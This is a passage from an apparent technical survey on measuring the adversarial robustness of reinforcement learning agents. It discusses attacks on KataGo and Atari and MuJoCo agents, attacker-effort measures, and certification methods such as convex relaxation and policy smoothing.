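These experiments also show that attacker settings borrowed from other games can be good enough to expose a weakness. Gleave and colleagues chose most of the important settings by trying 100 random combinations on two other games, and the attack still worked on the runner. But it did poorly in a wrestling game between four-legged robots, which wasn't one of the two tuning games either. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the attacker can influence fewer readings there (15, compared with 24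 in the same game between humanoids), though the borrowed settings could also be part of the reason.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same weakness in the strategy game StarCraft II, where retraining agents against fixed attackers protected them poorly. An existing defence, PATROL, worked with one agent and one attacker, but failed once the number of attackers changed and the attackers retrained.

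### Defended Go programs

Go programs provide a harder test for attackers, because they play far better than any human. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, nevertheless lost 97 percent of its games to an attacker that uses a "cyclic" attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group and then captures the whole ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

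- KataGo's developer added positions from cyclic attacks to its training games.
- Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker in turns for nine rounds.
- They also built a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old type was the cause.

In the table, "visits" measure how far the program searches ahead before each move. KataGo needs about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level. The last column gives the attacker's training compute, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, as a percentage of the program's.

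| Defence | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 4096 | 97% | 10% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | New, not cyclic | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | New cyclic | 4096 | 75% | 9% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
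| Nine rounds | Next in the series | 4096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Next in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | New cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The program that trained for nine rounds beat every attacker it had trained against, but not the next one in the series. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same idea, with a larger ring of stones or a different group inside it. An amateur could defend against all of them, but the program had apparently learned to recognise particular shapes rather than the general danger. The defended program was also weaker than undefended KataGo, which won 66 percent of their games at equal search.

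Some of the intermediate programs looked robust only because their attackers were weak. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight won few games against the programs they trained against, but the final attacker beat all three programs. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. The same happened with an attacker trained from an early starting point against the final program. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4096, where the next attacker in the series won 59 percent.

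### Changes that no attacker has to learn

A defence against small changes in the observation may also fail against larger, simpler ones. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, changed the images that Atari agents observe in ways that don't depend on the agent, such as altering the brightness, blurring the picture or rotating it by a degree or two. The study compares ordinary DQN agents with agents trained with Radial and with a version of SA-Reg for DQN. It measures harm as

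$$I = \frac{\text{score without change} - \text{score with change}}{\text{score without change} - \text{minimum score}}$$

so 0 means no harm and 1 means a complete failure.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Korkmaz's conclusion that ordinary training produces more robust agents. In the printed results for two games, almost every change ruined all the agents. The ordinary agents had an $I$ of at least 0.96 throughout, so the defended agents could not do much worse. The largest difference, from blurring in the game BankHeist, favours a defence, with an $I$ of 0.98 for the ordinary agent and 0.003 for the SA-Reg agent.

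The case for ordinary training rests on a figure in which Korkmaz varies the strength of four kinds of change. For instance, a moderate shift in brightness made a defended agent fail almost completely but hardly affected an ordinary one. This shows that a defence can make an agent more fragile in some respects. But the shift is far outside the small attack budget SA-Reg and Radial train for, so it doesn't contradict their results within that budget. Korkmaz also didn't train any attackers for this comparison, and an ordinary agent that tolerates a fixed change in brightness may still fail against a learned attack.

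Korkmaz suggests that the defences protect only against changes in fine detail, while brightness affects the whole image. That would explain the result for blurring, which removes fine detail, but it fits less well with the figure's results for rotation and compression errors. Korkmaz also counts these two as changes in fine detail, but they harmed the defended agents more.

### Why several attackers might help

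In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested larger populations of opponents in two simple games. Unlike Vinitsky and colleagues, they gave every training opponent as many steps as the agent. They then trained new attackers against the finished agent and counted how many steps an attacker needed to outperform it.

In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam. New attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to beat agents that had trained only against themselves for 25 million steps. They needed almost twice as long to beat agents that had trained against 80 opponents. In Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to infer it. Training against two opponents in this game protected agents about as well as training against 16.

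Czempin and Gleave suspect that the number of opponents an agent needs depends mainly on how many different strategies the game allows. This would fit the results in Go, where nine rounds produced nine attackers with much the same strategy. Work in other fields also suggests that training against varied attacks helps protect against unfamiliar ones. In *REPLICANT* (2026), malware detectors trained against a varied attacker resisted an unfamiliar one, while detectors trained against a repetitive attacker did not. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) suggests that a language model resisted unfamiliar attacks poorly because its training attacker had settled on a narrow set of approaches.

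But Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that several attackers could also help simply because at least one of them is likely to train well. *Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoid robots, describes how an attacker rewarded with the negative of the agent's reward may stop improving, so that the agent adapts to a weak opponent. Its remedy is a single attacker with a separate reward for making the robot fail. If weak attackers are the main problem, carefully tuning one attacker might work as well as training five. An experiment could compare the two approaches at equal compute, with new attackers trained against every finished agent.

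### Attacker effort as a measure

The tests of observation attacks in earlier sections fix the attacker's training, for example at 2 million steps, and measure the return that the agent keeps. Czempin and Gleave do the reverse. They fix the result that counts as a success and measure the training it takes. Tseng and colleagues define this measure formally for Go. For a program $\pi$ and a win rate $q$, it is

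$$C_q(\pi) = \min_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \left\{\mathrm{compute}(\tau) : \text{the attacker trained by } \tau \text{ wins at least a fraction } q \text{ of games}\right\}$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ contains every permitted way of training an attacker, with all attack methods and hyperparameters. The attacker may use no more compute per move than the program.

This measure suits a defence that delays attackers without stopping them. If an agent is available only through a service that limits queries, its owner may care more about whether an attack takes 1 million steps or 100 million than about what an attacker with unlimited access could do.

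However, testers who use this measure still need to tune their attackers. Since nobody can try everything in $\mathcal{T}$, any successful attack gives only an upper bound on $C_q$. A tester with poor attacker settings will overestimate the effort needed, just as they would overestimate the worst-case return. Limiting the attacker's access to the agent can have the same effect. In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman trained attackers against 20 different agents in a football game. Attackers that could observe the agent's internal calculations did as well after 5 million steps as attackers without this access did after 50 million, so a tester who tried only the second kind would have overestimated the effort about tenfold.

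The measured effort of an attack also depends on whether earlier training is counted. The attacker that won 75 percent of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo took 3671 GPU-days to train in total, or 9 percent of KataGo's training compute. But 3378 of these were spent on an earlier attacker, which was then trained further. An opponent who can download the earlier attacker needs only the other 293 GPU-days, or 0.7 percent.

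These figures also cast doubt on the claim in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that much more defensive training could plausibly make attacks require too much compute. The paper bases this claim on the earlier attacker, which needed 1155 GPU-days of additional training to win 47 percent of games against a defended KataGo from May 2023. Each gain in win rate took more compute than it did against undefended programs. A year later, KataGo had received more than twice as much defensive training, yet adapting the attack took a quarter as many GPU-days, and the adapted attack won more often.

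Expressing the attacker's effort as a share of the agent's training compute can mislead too. The vision transformer's figure of 467 percent is high mainly because the program took little compute to train, so it doesn't show that the program is robust. In Laser Tag, the same calculation makes the defence look worse, because training with 80 opponents takes 81 times as many steps in total, about 2 billion. An attacker that needs almost 30 million steps therefore uses about 1.5 percent as many steps as the defender, compared with up to 60 percent against an agent trained only against itself.

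Measuring effort only up to the first successful attack also leaves out what happens afterwards. In Laser Tag, attackers that kept training eventually outperformed the agents trained against many opponents, while attackers against the other agents got worse on average after about 20 million steps. The population defence therefore looks better when judged by the first success, but worse when judged by the average result at 50 million steps. A real attacker would keep the best version saved during training, so the later decline in attacks on the other agents offers them little protection.

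For this reason, it would be more informative to plot the lowest return found so far against the total number of steps used for attacks, including unsuccessful configurations. If a tester trains 432 PA-AD attackers for 2 million steps each and only one succeeds, the formula above counts 2 million steps, but an opponent who didn't know which settings to use might need hundreds of millions.

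## Can robustness be established without tuning attackers to each agent?

Testers could avoid searching for good attacker settings if they had a standard set of attacks that worked with the same settings against every agent, or a proof that no attacker can push the return below a certain value. Image classification has both standard attacks and proofs. In reinforcement learning, the strongest attacks still need training against each agent, and the available proofs guarantee almost nothing on long tasks such as HalfCheetah. On some short tasks, though, a proof can show that one agent is more robust than another even if the tester's attacks are weak.

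### Standard attacks in image classification

An image classifier is a network that assigns a label to a picture. An attack changes the pixels slightly to make the label wrong. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), works like the search in the critic attack but follows the gradient of the classifier's error. The tester chooses the step size, the number of steps and the number of random starting points.

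Weak attacks misled researchers in this field too. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used gradient-free attacks to lower the accuracy of several recent defences to nearly zero. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the underlying weakness. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

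Sometimes better settings for an existing attack were enough to expose a weak defence. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) searched over the settings of PGD and found that two fast defences only made adversarial images harder to find. A third defence gave some protection, but much less than its inventors had claimed.

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their own step size when progress stalls, each with a different loss function. The third looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted label. The fourth changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It doesn't use gradients, so a defence can't stop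 it by hiding them. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

A standard set of attacks can still miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 defences whose inventors had already tried to design attacks for them. They concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated, because each attack has to suit the defence it targets. AutoAttack is therefore a minimum standard for tests, and like any attack suite it gives only an upper bound on robustness.

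### What a reinforcement learning version would need

AutoAttack needs no training because a classifier's error can be calculated immediately. The program changes the image, runs the classifier and measures exactly how much the error grew. It can also calculate which pixel changes would increase the error further.

In HalfCheetah, the damage from a false observation may appear many steps later, and the attacker can't determine it from the agent's network, so RS, SA-RL and PA-AD have to train against the agent under test. MAD avoids training and could run with fixed settings, but it ignores the reward.

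A tester can fix the attacker's settings in advance but must still train the attacker against each agent. Andam and colleagues' suite, for example, uses the same grids of settings for every agent. The grids have to be large because no single configuration is reliable. An attacker that adjusts its own learning rate during training would be closer to AutoAttack.

Self-adjustment is harder here than in PGD, which can measure its progress exactly after every step. If an agent's return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 500, an average over ten episodes has a standard error of about 158. An attacker that has just improved by 50 points may therefore seem to have got worse, and the program would reduce the learning rate at the wrong time. Averaging over more episodes would help but use up training time.

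### Proving what the agent will do

A proof of robustness covers every permitted attacker, including those nobody has trained. The most direct method computes bounds on the agent's action for all permitted observations. Convex relaxation, which some defences use in their training losses, computes these bounds one network layer at a time.

Suppose the agent observes one number, whose true value is 1, and the attack budget is 0.1. The network has two hidden units, and its action is the first unit's output minus the second's. The crudest version of the calculation runs as follows:

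1. The observation $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1.
2. The first unit computes $\max(0, x)$, so its output lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The second computes $\max(0, x - 0.5)$, so its output lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
3. The action therefore lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7.

These limits are correct but loose, because the action is 0.5 for every permitted observation. Step 3 combines the lowest output of one unit with the highest output of the other, although no single observation produces both. Better methods keep each unit's output as a formula in $x$. Here they would subtract $x - 0.5$ from $x$ and get exactly 0.5.

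Such formulas stop being exact when a unit's input $z$ can be either negative or positive, because $\max(0, z)$ has a bend at zero. If $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the method replaces the bent curve with the region between straight lines:

$$\max(0, z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad \max(0,z) \ge 0, \qquad \max(0,z) \ge z$$

With $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, the upper line allows an output of 0.75 at $z = 0$, where the real output is 0. This region is convex, which gives the method its name. Each layer can add more slack, so the final limits may be much wider than the range of actions an attacker can cause.

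When an agent picks from a list of actions, its network gives each action a score. If the preferred action's lowest possible score is higher than every other action's highest possible score, no permitted shift can change the agent's choice. This guarantee is called an action certificate. For a robot with continuous torques, almost any shift changes the action slightly, so the proof can give only a range of torques.

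### Why certified actions don't settle the return

If every action in an episode has a certificate, and neither the game nor the agent involves chance, an attacker can't change the episode, so the agent's return under attack equals its ordinary return.

This argument fails if even one action lacks a certificate. Suppose an agent drives along a road for 1000 steps, and every action is certified except the tenth, when an attacker can make it take the wrong exit. Although 99.9 percent of the actions are certified, the certificates apply only to states on the original road. After the wrong exit, the agent is in states that the test never checked, and the attacker may be able to control every later action. A high share of certified actions therefore does not guarantee a minimum return. If each action independently had a 99.9 percent chance of being certifiable, only about 37 percent of 1000-step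 episodes would be certifiable at every step.

Action certificates can also be stricter than necessary. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a Pong player's actions matter much more when the ball is approaching the paddle than when it is moving away. An attacker that can change only unimportant actions does little harm, but the certificates for those actions still fail.

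One way to handle the gaps is to follow every episode that an attacker might cause. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, do this for agents that choose from a list of actions by estimating the value of each. They first smooth the agent by averaging each estimate over many copies of the observation with random noise added. A small shift barely changes the set of noisy copies, so the average can't change much. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the choice can't change under any shift shorter than

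$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. The length of a shift is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of squared changes. In an image of 84 by 84 pixels, a change of $\epsilon$ in every pixel has length $84\epsilon$.

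The same formula gives the shift needed to induce each of the other actions. At every step, the program lists the actions within the attacker's reach, simulates the game for each and continues from the resulting states. The lowest final score is a lower bound on the return under attack. This bound is exact in the small grid world, but here it may be too low because the list may contain actions that no real shift can induce.

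The number of episodes can grow quickly, reaching about a million with two possible actions at each of 20 steps. Wu and colleagues skip branches that can't matter and reuse earlier results, but on Pong they still got non-zero guarantees only for a small range of budgets. The method also requires a deterministic game, and it can't cover HalfCheetah, where the attacker could induce infinitely many torques.

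### Certificates on the whole return

Kumar and colleagues avoid this search by adding noise to the agent's observation at every step and certifying the result of the whole episode. Their attacker has a total budget $B$ for the episode, which limits the combined Euclidean length of all its shifts. The attacker may spread this budget evenly or concentrate it on a few important steps.

Suppose the noisy agent wins a game with probability $p$ when there is no attacker. Under any attacker within the budget, it still wins with probability at least

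$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

Similar formulas already existed for images, but in a game the attacker can watch the agent's actions, infer something about the noise and choose the next shift accordingly. The noisy observations then no longer follow the simple normal distribution that the older proof required. Kumar and colleagues prove that this adaptation can't push the win rate below the bound. In the worst possible game, the attacker can do equally well by using its whole budget to shift one number in the first observation.

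These are the guaranteed win rates for two agents:

| $B/\sigma$ | Agent that wins 99% without attack | Agent that wins 80% without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 44% |
| 2 | 63% | 12% |
| 3 | 25% | 2% |
| 4 | 5% | below 1% |

More noise lowers $B/\sigma$ but also makes the game harder for the agent. If doubling the noise lowers $B/\sigma$ from 2 to 1 but cuts the ordinary win rate from 99 to 80 percent, the guaranteed win rate falls from 63 to 44 percent.

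For games with more than two possible scores, the same formula applies to the probability of scoring above each threshold $x$. If the return $R$ can't be negative, adding up these probabilities gives a lower bound on its average under attack:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\mathrm{attack}}] \ge \int_0^\infty \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(P(R > x)\big) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right) dx$$

Estimating the probabilities requires many ordinary episodes but no attacker. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each certificate and subtracted a margin for sampling error, so the guarantee holds with 95 percent confidence. It applies to the agent with noise, not to the original one.

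Wu and colleagues derive a similar guarantee for the median return. With a budget of $\epsilon$ per step over $H$ steps, the combined length of the shifts is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{H}$. If this limit is twice the standard deviation of the noise, the median under attack is at least the return that the noisy agent exceeds in about 98 percent of ordinary episodes. They also bound the mean, but much more loosely, because that bound assumes only that the return lies between the lowest and highest values the game allows.

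### How much the proofs can guarantee

Kumar and colleagues obtained useful guarantees on short tasks. They tested Cartpole (balancing a pole), Mountain Car, a single round of Pong (usually about 100 steps), and 250 steps of Freeway (moving a chicken across a busy road). On Cartpole and Pong, the noisy agent's guaranteed average was higher than the measured average of an undefended agent under attack.

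The guarantee became useless for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has 21 points. The formula covers the worst possible game, in which one false observation could ruin every later round. In real Pong, the rounds hardly depend on each other, so an attacker needs a larger total budget to affect more of them, but the amount of noise the agent can tolerate doesn't increase with the number of rounds.

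The same problem is much worse in MuJoCo. If an attacker shifts all 17 HalfCheetah readings by 0.15 at each of 1000 steps, the shifts have a combined length of $0.15\sqrt{17{,}000}$, or about 19.6. The last column of the table gives the noise needed for a modest guarantee that an agent which exceeds some return in 99 percent of ordinary episodes will still exceed it in half of its episodes under attack.

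| Task | Combined length of the shifts | Noise needed |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 19.6 | 8.4 |
| Hopper | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| Walker2d | 6.5 | 2.8 |

With noise 8.4 times each reading's usual standard deviation, a HalfCheetah agent would get almost no information from any single observation. It could hardly run well enough for a guarantee on its return to be useful. Part of the problem is that the proof covers attackers that the usual tests forbid, such as one that shifts a single reading by 19.6 standard deviations at the first step.

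The bound that Andam and colleagues use in RaC-SA, which limits how much an attack can reduce return, provides another kind of certificate without added noise. A tester could use convex relaxation to find an upper limit for $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the change in the agent's action probabilities under attack, and subtract the resulting loss from the ordinary return. But the bound is so loose that, with a discount factor of 0.99, the result is useful only if the average change is below 0.005. For an action drawn from a normal distribution, this means attacks can shift the mean by no more than about 1.3 percent of the standard deviation. Few agents that react to their observations are likely to change so little.

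A certificate also depends on a correct proof. According to Andam and colleagues, the original bound for SA-Reg used a wrong constant. At a discount factor of 0.99, the error is small (about 19,800 times the largest single-step reward instead of 20,000 times), but the bound is so loose that testing with more attackers would probably never have revealed it.

### Smoothed agents need their own attacks

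Kumar and colleagues also attacked their noisy agents and found them far more robust than the certificates guaranteed. They couldn't tell whether the certificates were too loose or the attacks too weak. Their attack estimates which action the agent would prefer on average over 128 random draws of noise, but the agent acts on only one draw. A shift that works on average can therefore fail on the draw the agent acts on.

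Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) argue in *Breaking the Barrier* that earlier tests overestimated the robustness of smoothed agents because the attacks weren't suited to them. Ordinary PGD searches without noise for a perturbation that changes the agent's action, so the agent's noise may cancel the perturbation's effect. Their Smoothed Attack adds noise of the same size as the agent's during the search and lowers the probability of the action the smoothed agent would choose.

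They tested it on their own smoothed agent, S-DQN, which tries to remove the noise from each image before choosing an action. The table gives the average scores at a budget of 0.05 per pixel:

| Game | No attack | PGD | Smoothed PGD | PA-AD | Smoothed PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

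On Freeway, a tester who used only ordinary PGD would conclude that the agent loses 6 percent of its score, when it can lose at least 81 percent. Adapted PGD also did more harm there than PA-AD, even though PA-AD trains a policy against the agent and PGD trains nothing. A fixed suite with ordinary PGD would have missed the weakness, and more PGD steps might not have helped if the search still ignored the noise. Tramèr and colleagues described the same problem for images. Adapting the attack made no significant difference for Sun and colleagues' smoothed PPO agents, so it isn't always necessary.

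A stronger attack doesn't invalidate a correct certificate, because the return can't fall below the certified value while the attacker stays within the certified budget. Sun and colleagues criticise the attack-based measurements of earlier smoothed agents' robustness. They also found that these agents earned much less than unsmoothed agents when neither was attacked, and hardly more when both were.

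How an agent uses noise also affects what one can prove about it. Suppose action values can range from 0 to 10, and two actions average 5.2 and 5.0 over noisy copies of an image. The formula of Wu and colleagues then guarantees that the choice won't change only for shifts of up to $0.025\sigma$. Sun and colleagues instead have the agent pick an action for each noisy copy and take a vote. If it picks the first action for 90 percent of the copies and the second for 10 percent, the guarantee covers shifts of up to $1.28\sigma$, about fifty times as large. Voting does better here because the difference between the two actions is small but consistent.

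### Using both bounds

A certificate gives a lower bound $L$ on the worst-case return, and an attack suite gives an upper bound:

$$L \ \le\ J_{\mathrm{wc}}(\pi)\ \le\ \min_i J(\pi \circ \nu_i)$$

The certified lower bound on the worst-case return and the upper bound from an attack have to refer to the same agent, including any noise it adds, and to the same attack budget. When the bounds meet, the worst-case return is known and no further tuning can produce a stronger attacker. Wu and colleagues found no gap between their search-based certificate and the return under PGD over a wide range of budgets. But some agents with the same return under PGD had very different certificates. The agents with lower certificates may have weaknesses that PGD missed, or their certificates may be loose.

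Kumar et al. and Wu et al. compare the two bounds only in graphs, so this example uses invented numbers. A noisy agent wins 99 percent of its Pong rounds without an attack, and $B/\sigma$ is 1.5. The certificate guarantees a win rate of at least 80 percent. A standard attack lowers the rate to 97 percent, and one adapted to the noise lowers it to 88 percent. The worst-case win rate is therefore between 80 and 88 percent, so even a perfectly tuned attacker could lower it by at most another 8 points.

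Suppose an undefended agent wins every round without an attack, but only 70 percent under a simple one. Its worst-case win rate is at most 70 percent, so the noisy agent is more robust. A stronger attack wouldn't change this conclusion, because it could only lower the undefended agent's worst-case figure further. If the simple attack had left the undefended agent with 85 percent, the comparison would be undecided, and the tester would need a stronger attack on that agent or a tighter certificate for the noisy one. Comparing two agents by attacks alone is riskier, because a weak attack on either agent can reverse their ranking.

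The results of Kumar and colleagues on Cartpole and the single round of Pong make it possible to establish robustness without tuning attackers to each agent. On HalfCheetah, the RaC-SA agent had a return of 4802 against the strongest of 2328 attackers, but without a useful lower bound, its worst-case return could be anywhere below that. Testers on HalfCheetah still have to train attackers against each agent, and they have no proof of how much further a stronger attacker could reduce the return.
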